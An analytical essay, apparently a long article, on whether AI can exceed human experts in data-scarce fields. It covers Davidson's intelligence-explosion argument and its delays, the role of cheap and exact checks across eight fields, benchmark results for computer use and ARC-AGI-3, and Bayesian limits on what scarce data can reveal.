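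### Davidson's case for a more efficient successor

Even a large speed-up wouldn't show that AI can find a better way of learning, because companies could be progressing by writing code faster and producing more training data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel infers that data drive most of the progress. Developers of open models stay only months behind the leaders, and they can easily copy training data by questioning a rival's model, while its training tricks are hidden. He doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years.

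Davidson argues in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) that this will change once AI does the research. An intelligence explosion here means a period in which AI improves its own software inside a data centre and each improvement speeds up the next. Davidson says companies plan to make AI superhuman at AI research first, then have it design a learning method that needs as few examples as a person does, or fewer. This is his reply to the objection that automating every job would require millions of examples of each, since companies don't plan to do it with today's methods.

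His argument depends on a distinction between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can train a network for either game. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. The human way of learning evolved on the savanna, yet people can use it to learn string theory. So an algorithm that AI develops on digital tasks should also work on tasks in the physical world, even if no network trained on the digital tasks does.

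Unlike evolution, AI companies can also aim for this kind of transfer. Davidson proposes developing an algorithm on coding and mathematics, then checking whether it also learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or a government's tangled IT systems. The checks would also include a few physical tasks, and researchers would keep only the algorithms that pass.

Humans prove that efficient learning is possible, but a method for achieving it in AI may still be hard to find. Davidson sees several possibilities. Models could retain far more of what they learn in context, perhaps by storing their own internal representations instead of words. Synthetic data could help them learn more from each real example, and large numbers of AI researchers could look for entirely new methods. He is less sure that ordinary training from scratch will become as efficient as human learning.

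The argument from AlphaZero is good, but the games it learned all had exact rules and complete information, and it could practice them as much as computing time allowed. An algorithm may transfer well among tasks that share these conditions and still fail at tasks that lack them. Davidson's physical checks would reveal such failures, but only as quickly as the physical tasks give results.

### Two delays he accepts

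Davidson expects AI to match human researchers while still learning less efficiently than they do, because its speed, numbers and knowledge will compensate. But that knowledge comes from people. Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it, and the original paper alone would not have been enough. When AI invents a replacement for the transformer, no such material will exist, and AI could then be worse than human researchers at working with the new technique.

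He calls what it takes to make up for this the *paradigm tax*. An AI system can write up its invention, but its successors will learn little from a handful of papers. The system would have to produce a large and varied collection of examples, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human writing. Companies could also make up for the problem by improving the learning method itself.

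The other delay comes from the need for better training data. Developers now improve data largely by extracting what people already know. For example, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once AI is better than the bankers, their demonstrations won't help, and it will have to make better ones itself. It can do this by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training on the answer, so that the next model can do equally good work quickly. Reinforcement learning already produces superhuman examples where there is a way to check the answers. But Davidson accepts that creating such data takes more work and more computing than extracting it from experts.

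He would be surprised if these delays more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion. He argues that they won't stop it from accelerating, because they will slow every stage by roughly the same proportion. If every stage takes 50 percent longer, a stage that would have been shorter than the last is still shorter.

### Whether the handicap stays the same

The claim is easy to state exactly. Let T_n be the time that step n would take without the handicap, with each step r times as long as the one before, and let h_n be the factor by which the handicap lengthens it. Steps keep getting shorter as long as

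h_{n+1}/h_n < 1/r

So Davidson's argument still holds if the handicap grows slowly enough. If each step is 20 percent shorter than the one before (r = 0.8), the handicap can grow by up to 25 percent per step before acceleration stops.

| Handicap | Time for ten steps | Length of tenth step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 months | 1.6 months |
| 50 percent longer, first three steps only | 68 months | 1.6 months |
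| 50 percent longer at every step | 80 months | 2.4 months |
| 1.5 times as long at first, factor grows 10 percent per step | 108 months | 5.7 months |
| 1.5 times as long at first, factor grows 30 percent per step | 216 months | 25.6 months |
| Six extra months at every step | 114 months | 7.6 months |

A delay that lengthens every step by the same percentage leaves the acceleration intact, but one that adds six months to every step means that no step can ever take less than six months, however clever the AI becomes. Building a new collection of training examples could cause either kind of delay. If AI can write the examples faster at each stage, the delay shrinks along with everything else, but if writing them requires a long run on the same computers each time, the delay stays the same length.

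The summary of Davidson's article describes the paradigm tax as a handicap that recurs equally at every stage, but the main text describes it as a one-time handicap, after which companies' learning methods can master concepts that people never wrote about. The one-time version is more plausible if research produces methods that learn from fewer examples. A method that halves the number of examples needed also halves the data that must be collected for the next invention. But if AI first finds other kinds of improvements, the gaps in the data accumulate, and its fifth invention may build on four others that no human has explained.

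The quality problem is more worrying, because better demonstrations may become harder to produce as the standard rises. Suppose one attempt in ten produces a demonstration better than the current standard. After training, the standard is higher, and the improved model may beat it one time in ten again, or only one time in a hundred. In the second case, a single round of training has made each better demonstration take ten times as many attempts. Davidson points out that data in many areas have already come close to the best human work without an obvious slowdown. That is some evidence that the effect is small, but approaching the best human work is a different task from surpassing it.

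### Reed's objections

Reed had already criticised this picture in Transformer's earlier article. AI research takes many skills besides programming, including coordinating dozens of research projects and running computing clusters the size of small cities. Because so much of the know-how is unrecorded, he expects small frictions to add several years. He thinks even a very good automated researcher would be worst at inventing new paradigms.

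The point about unrecorded skills applies mainly to the period before AI can do the research, and Davidson largely agrees about that period. He says a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of data about code but little about research taste. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI developers, told Transformer that building these environments depends heavily on scarce human experts and that rushing it produces "slop". AI companies have an advantage over a law firm or a chip factory because the people who know how to do AI research already work for them.

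TasteVal weakens part of Reed's case. Models have become good at choosing small experiments, possibly as a by-product of general improvement and without a large archive of researchers' decisions to train on. No comparable test measures how well models manage a research organisation.

Jaffe and Sherburn offer some evidence on new paradigms that seems to favour Reed. They had a model classify 540 of the final solutions that AI researchers submitted. Most tuned a known recipe or combined published components, some changed a component, and none contained a new one. A search through about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs found none either. But the human experts didn't invent a new component either. Of their solutions, 92 percent tuned or combined existing methods and 8 percent modified one. Anyone with only forty hours on a single chip has little reason to gamble on a new idea, so we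 can't tell from this test who would be better at finding one.

### Inventing an ability that the inventor lacks

Patel asks whether AI systems that lack human-level sample efficiency can solve the research problems involved in achieving it, but leaves the answer to a later essay. It is logically possible, because evolution produced the human brain by blind trial and error over an immense number of lives, learning very little from each trial. An inventor who needs many attempts can succeed if each attempt takes few resources and a checker can recognise success.

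Both conditions partly hold for research on sample efficiency. A researcher can measure how well a network does after a fixed amount of text, and the experiments are small because the aim is to learn from little data. At $14 each, a million attempts with the billion-parameter network would cost $14 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. An AI doing this research could try far more ideas than any person has had time to try, much as it can with proofs.

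However, the small network may be too small. People learn from a lifetime of words with a brain of roughly 100 trillion synapses, and a method that works only at that size would fail in the cheap experiments. One pass through 270 million tokens with a network of 100 trillion parameters takes about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, or $280,000 at the same price, not counting the considerable extra cost of spreading such a network over many chips. A company could afford hundreds of these attempts but not a million, so AI would have to choose its experiments well, as it must in a laboratory.

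Davidson acknowledges a related obstacle, which he classes as a shortage of computing rather than data. Some improvements work better with larger training runs, but the supply of chips hardly grows in an intelligence explosion driven by software. He writes that if progress would be half as fast without larger runs, this could "very plausibly" block the explosion.

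## What separates the successes from the failures

Language models have outperformed recruited experts at choosing small machine learning experiments, but models that predict how cells respond to an intervention hardly improve on simple formulas. The table compares the eight cases on conditions that might explain such differences. Three cases have two rows each because one half went much better than the other.

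| Field | Existing data | Cost and delay of one check | Reliability of the check | Simulator | Reset | AI against the best people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and chess | None needed | A fraction of a cent, seconds | Exact | Exact | Yes | Well ahead |
| Mathematics | Large literature, but no proofs of open conjectures | Almost nothing, often seconds | Exact | Not needed | Yes | Ahead on many open conjectures |
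| Atari and Minecraft | Little or none for Atari, 2,541 hours for Minecraft | Almost nothing, minutes | Exact | Learned, with growing errors | Yes | Ahead of novices on 15 of 26 Atari games |
| Driving | Hundreds of millions of miles | Years, for fatal crashes | Noisy | Learned | Only in simulation | Runs a taxi service, no clear comparison |
| Fusion control | Few records of new plasma shapes | Time on an expensive machine | Good | Good | Yes | About level with engineers' controllers |
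| New materials | 48,000 stable crystals | Hours for a calculation or a synthesis | Disputed | Good for stability, poor for synthesis | Yes | Faster, but few useful materials so far |
| Protein structure | About 100,000 structures and billions of sequences | Months to years, $70,000 or more | High | Unreliable | Yes | Far beyond anyone working unaided |
| Cell responses | Hundreds of millions of cells, few interventions | Days to weeks | Noisy | Poor | Partly | Little better than simple formulas |
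| Laboratory experiments | Published papers | Hours to months | Noisy | Mostly none | Partly | No fair comparison yet |
| Forecasting and diagnosis | News and case reports | Weeks to years | One outcome per case | None | No | Level with professional forecasters, ahead of generalist doctors in simulated cases |
| AI research | Large literature | A few dollars and hours when small, $100 million and months at full size | Noisy but repeatable | Small networks stand in for large ones | Yes | Ahead of recruited experts on small experiments |

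### Which conditions go with success

The amount of existing data is a poor guide to success. AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, while CellGemma trained on 564 million cells and still recovers only about half of the predictable signal. It matters more whether the data contain what the model has to predict. The protein archive pairs each sequence with its shape, which is what AlphaFold has to produce, but a measurement of an untreated cell doesn't show what a drug would do to it.

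Stanford physicist Qi points out in *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026) that scientific papers usually leave out the failed attempts and practical tricks behind a result, so each new student has to rediscover them. A model trained on papers lacks this information too. Qi expects AI systems to collect some of the missing records once they operate instruments themselves.

AI is furthest ahead of people where answers can be checked quickly and exactly and the system can start again from the same position. DeBardeleben gives a small example from graph theory. Mathematicians keep a public table of the largest known networks in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points lie within a set number of steps of each other. A computer can check a proposed record almost at once. By 7 October 2026, researchers had replaced records 192 times that year, in 80 of the table's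 126 entries. The log is incomplete, and DeBardeleben doesn't claim it proves that AI caused the rise.

Cheap checks, exact checks and resets usually occur together, so eight cases are too few to show which of them matters most. Fusion is a partial exception. Time on a real tokamak is expensive, but controllers trained entirely in simulation worked from their first discharge, so a good simulator can evidently make up for expensive checks.

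Protein structure and forecasting did better than their rows in the table would suggest. People had already paid for the protein measurements before DeepMind began, and forecasting bots matched professionals, despite slow feedback, by applying what they had learned from other data. AlphaProof and Dreamer 4 did worse than expected, since practice teaches little when the learner almost never succeeds. AlphaProof failed on four out of five combinatorics problems despite having a perfect checker, and Dreamer 4 found a diamond in seven of 1,000 games.

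Transfer seems to bring AI systems roughly to the level of human experts, while most of the results far beyond that level came from practice or measurements. That makes sense if human writing mainly passes on what people already know. Diagnosis and AI research are partial exceptions, since the models outscored the people they were compared with without practising on those cases. Both results may be due to the models being trained on a wider range of text than those people had read. These are only reasonable guesses, because there are so few cases.

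### What a slow check costs

If 1 percent of an AI system's proposed answers are right, it needs 100 attempts on average to find a correct one. Checking each answer might take a second and cost a tenth of a cent in one field, but take a week and cost $1,000 in another.

| | One-second check | One-week check |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, average wait | 100 seconds | 100 weeks |
| One at a time, average cost | 10 cents | $100,000 |
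| 50 at a time, average wait | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 weeks |
| 50 at a time, average cost | 13 cents | $127,000 |

A batch of 50 has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 percent, chance of containing a correct answer, so the search takes 2.5 batches on average. Running the experiments in parallel cuts the average wait from almost two years to less than three weeks. It costs about a quarter more, because the laboratory pays for the whole batch even if the first answer in it is right. It also works only if the attempts are independent, so a chemist who needs each result to plan the next experiment still has to wait 100 weeks on average.

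Many laboratories could afford that search, but none could afford to train a model on it. Suppose the model needs 10,000 correct answers before training improves it noticeably, which means about a million attempts. Run 50 at a time, those attempts would take under six hours and cost $1,000 with the one-second check, but would take 383 years and cost $1 billion with the one-week check. Weak sample efficiency therefore hinders learning a skill much more than finding a single answer.

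Good judgement is worth more where checks are slow and expensive. A system that raises its success rate from 1 to 10 percent needs, on average, 90 fewer attempts per success. That saves 9 cents if each attempt costs a tenth of a cent, and $90,000 if each costs $1,000.

An inaccurate check creates more work for the laboratory. If 1 percent of the proposed answers are right, and the check accepts all of those plus 5 percent of the wrong ones, only about 17 percent of the accepted answers will be right. The laboratory will then have to recheck every accepted answer.

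### Patel's case that tasks must be replayable

In August 2026 Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task must have a reliable check and must also be replayable, so that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel.

Patel's evidence is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Success is easy to check, for example by whether the model ordered the right item. Yet he found progress much slower than in programming. A developer can copy a software project a thousand times and have a thousand agents add the same missing feature, but Amazon would soon block a thousand bots going through its checkout. Developers can build imitations of Amazon, Gmail and Slack for models to practise on, but so far this has taken a great deal of human work.

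Patel also mentions other possible causes. Pretraining data contain much less good visual material than text, and an hour of video takes up as much of a model's input as about a million tokens of text. Either could slow progress in computer use even if every website were replayable, so the example supports his argument but doesn't isolate the effect of replayability.

The claim of slow progress is also largely out of date, since models had passed the human baseline on short computer tasks before Patel's essay appeared. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel that models scored perhaps 15 percent on OSWorld, a test of fairly short desktop tasks, when his company first released computer use in 2024, and 65 to 70 percent by early 2026. In March, according to FoxxeLabs' *GPT-5.4 Becomes First AI to Surpass Human Computer Control Performance*, an OpenAI model scored 75.0 percent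 on a revised version of the test, above the human baseline of 72.4. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 percent on 1 August and the best agent at 90.2.

Longer tasks are harder. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to the research group Epoch AI. The grader gives partial credit at an average of 27 checkpoints per task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a partial score of 72.6 percent at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent at 75 minutes for the company's previous model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises further improvement.

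Partial scores make the models look more dependable than they are. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9 percent, but it fully completed only 41.7 percent of the tasks, on a version of the test that Anthropic had modified. On the tasks it didn't finish, it must have earned about 62 percent of the credit on average. That may be good enough for a draft report, but a tax return is useless if a third of the steps are missing.

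These gains are consistent with Patel's explanation. He expected models to improve at computer use once AI could build convincing copies of websites, and such copies may partly explain why they did. OpenAI also ran its test on the tasks that work offline, which are the easiest for a developer to reset. So the scores show that models can learn computer use, but not that they can learn it without replayable practice.

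Patel's harder examples are building a company, winning a court case and running an election campaign. Nobody can repeat the same one a thousand times. Each attempt takes months or years, the world changes as it goes on, and a person who succeeded can't go back and alter one decision to see whether it mattered. If a model can learn such skills only from real attempts, it will have very few to learn from.

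### The bet on general learning

AI developers hope that models won't need vast amounts of data in each new field. They train models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied settings, aiming to produce a general ability to plan, recover from mistakes and learn within a session. The inefficient training would then happen only once, and billions of later sessions would benefit from it. Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen over the past two years to billions of dollars a year.

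Amodei defended this view in early 2026 in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He compared reinforcement learning with the history of language models. GPT-1, which OpenAI trained mostly on fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text, and models began to generalise only when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the internet. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as developers move from mathematics contests to programming and then to many other tasks. He said the aim is not to teach every skill, just as pretraining does not aim to show a model every possible sentence.

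Amodei used programming as his example of learning at work. A new employee may need six months to get to know a company's code, whereas a model can read the code into its context and start. Patel replied that code is unusual because it is a written record of nearly everything the newcomer has to learn. His video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's, and most of that isn't written down. Patel also cites, as evidence against the bet, Amodei's explanation that models may do worse with long inputs if they trained on short ones. If training on short tasks doesn't prepare a model for long ones, Patel argues, training on office work may not prepare it to build a business.

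Amodei was less sure about tasks whose results can't be clearly checked, such as making a fundamental scientific discovery. He said he was almost certain there was a reliable way to get there, but that if any uncertainty remained, it was about those tasks.

The best evidence for the bet comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by trying things. In May 2026 the leading models failed almost completely, with scores of 0.43 and 0.18 percent in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. A few months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9 percent.

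The number of moves matters more here than the score, because it measures how much experience the player needed. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level. Astra used fewer moves than the median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It used a compact notation of its own to write down the rules it discovered, and planned with them. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than models even after models could finish the games.

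In these games, a model learned from less experience than a typical person, without any change to its weights. The comparison is with ordinary players, not the best. The result also depended on memory. Astra scored 99.9 percent when the test software preserved its earlier reasoning between moves, but at most 62.7 percent when it could keep only the notes it chose to write.

ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. A single surprising result in such a game disproves a hypothesis for good, but in biology it may come from a contaminated sample. Developers can also produce any number of similar games, so a model could have practised the general skill of solving them. When Li and colleagues tested models on real social science data, the models revised their theories a great deal, but not in proportion to their errors. A fair test of the bet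 would give the model and a specialist the same few experiments in an unfamiliar field with noisy results.

### A limit on the learner and a limit on the evidence

An AI system may fail to find an answer because it uses the data poorly or because the data don't contain the answer. A better learning method can help in the first case, but in the second, no human or AI could find the answer from those data alone.

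Bayes' rule makes the difference exact. For two theories A and B,

odds of A after the data = odds of A before × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

P(data | A) is the probability of seeing these data if A is true. When both theories predict the data equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the data don't change the odds. An ideal reasoner can still prefer one theory because it is simpler. A weaker reasoner may not get even that far, because it never thinks of A or can't work out what A predicts.

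AI can surpass people in a field only if there is a gap between what the best specialists conclude from the data and what the data support. Yudkowsky has long argued that this gap is enormous. His 2008 story *That Alien Message* imagines an Earth where the average person is as clever as a very bright student today. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit a second, and stop after about four million bits. Scientists work out that the bits form a picture of a world with five dimensions. To avoid fooling themselves, they show the first 32 rows of the picture to students who haven't seen it, and test whether the students' theories predict the other 224. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and by the fifth, the scientists know the physics of that world well enough to predict nearly everything in it.

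Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He writes that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as the leading one. He accepts that each new bit can rule out at most about half of the remaining possibilities on average, but argues that people who hear of a limit assume, without reason, that it lies near their own level.

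The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that the frames fit far too many theories. Under Newton's law of gravitation, all masses attract each other, so two apples falling side by side should drift together. For 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which moves each apple about a nanometre in ten seconds. (The post gives about a tenth of that distance because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the argument.) A webcam can't detect that movement, and a light breeze pushes the apples several billion times harder than gravity pulls them together.

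The webcam would show two objects speeding up at the same rate in the same direction, not towards each other. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything with a constant force. To prefer Newton's law, the reasoner would have to assume an unseen object some 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple. General relativity is even harder to infer, because astronomers needed telescopes and an eclipse to measure how its predictions differ from Newton's. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio for these two theories is therefore almost exactly 1. More frames don't help much, because the two-thousandth frame of a falling apple adds almost no information to the first twenty. At the end, titotal reveals that the post's two pictures, of an apple and of grass, are computer graphics made without either theory.

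Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than it seems. Yudkowsky claims that an ideal reasoner would think of general relativity, while titotal mostly argues that it couldn't have good grounds for believing it. Thinking of the right theory is an advantage because a researcher then knows which experiment to run, but someone still has to run it. In the 1790s, Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between heavy balls with apparatus shielded from draughts. An ordinary recording of falling objects would not have contained that information.

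Specialists probably fall further short of what their data support in some fields than in others. AlphaFold's nearest rival had access to the same public archive but made almost three times the error, so the archive had contained much more information than anyone was extracting. Mathematics is an extreme case, because only the reasoning is missing. In cell biology, however, more reasoning about untreated cells can't replace experiments that intervene in them.

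### How much more intelligence would help

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei treats this as a question of economics. Extra intelligence helps only until something else becomes the limit, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five such limits: the speed of the outside world, data, the unpredictability of some systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics.

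Particle physics is his example of missing data. Physicists have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and he doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. He cites chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially, as an example of unpredictability. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000.

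Amodei still expects intelligence to achieve a great deal in biology, because people can often find ways around these limits. A better researcher might invent a test on cells that replaces a slow experiment on animals. He thinks perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of biology's progress. He also thinks more talent could produce at least ten times as many of these discoveries each year. He notes that the same few people often make several of them. Some also came late. Biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

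CRISPR is a good example of evidence that went unused, though its value is easier to see in hindsight. The same journals described many other oddities of bacteria that led nowhere, and someone in 1990 would have had to test a good number of them to find the useful one. The more they had to test, the less of the 25 years a cleverer researcher could have saved. Amodei runs an AI company, so he also has an interest in a high estimate of the time saved.

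DeBardeleben reaches a similar view from a stronger assumption, that AI does every scientific task on a computer better than people do. He argues that measurements would still be scarce, because no amount of reasoning can supply one that nobody has made. He accepts most of the opposing argument, that such an AI would also be better at choosing experiments and interpreting their results, so nothing would remain scarce. In his example, AI agents propose 10,000 materials for an extreme environment, and simulations narrow these to 40. The laboratory chooses six to make, but its instruments have time to measure only two. Doubling the number of proposals would not increase the number of measurements, although better proposals would make the two measurements more valuable.

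He also cites an experiment by Pal and colleagues in which an AI system kept building on its own ideas for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts took it no further from where it had started, and it was mostly finding new links among concepts it already had. The experiment tested only one system with one design, but it suggests that past some point, a new measurement is more useful than another round of thought.

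### Which premises survive

The argument that AI could not surpass humans in data-scarce fields had three premises: that present AI systems need many examples to learn each skill, that these fields offer few, and that nothing can substitute for the missing ones.

Go, mathematics and driving all support premise 1, because the systems needed far more practice than people do. Go doesn't refute the argument as a whole, because practice is freely available in Go, so the field was never short of data and premise 2 doesn't apply to it. For the same reason, premise 2 only partly applies to small experiments in AI research.

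Premise 1 is weakest where a model learns within a session. Opus 5.5 needed only about two dozen experiments per task to outdo the experts in AI research, and Astra needed fewer moves than most people in games it had never seen. EfficientZero V2 learned some Atari games with as little real play as a novice. In each case, much of the model's ability came from earlier training or simulated practice, so these results could equally count against premise 3.

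Premise 3 is false for mathematics, magnetic control of a fusion plasma and most protein structures. An exact checker made up for scarce data in mathematics, a simulator based on known equations did so in plasma control, and an archive supplemented by evolutionary information did so for proteins. The premise is also weaker in forecasting and diagnosis, where general knowledge has replaced much of the field-specific experience, at least up to the level of professional forecasters and generalist doctors. It mostly holds for making new materials, for high-temperature superconductors and for the responses of unfamiliar cells, where the simulators are poor and the archives lack the right measurements.

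Laboratory experiments have been mostly inconclusive so far. GPT-5's early suggestions count against premise 3, but GPT-5 then had far more experiments than the people it was compared with.

Even where all three premises hold, the conclusion that AI can't exceed the best humans also depends on specialists getting more from the scarce data than the machine does.
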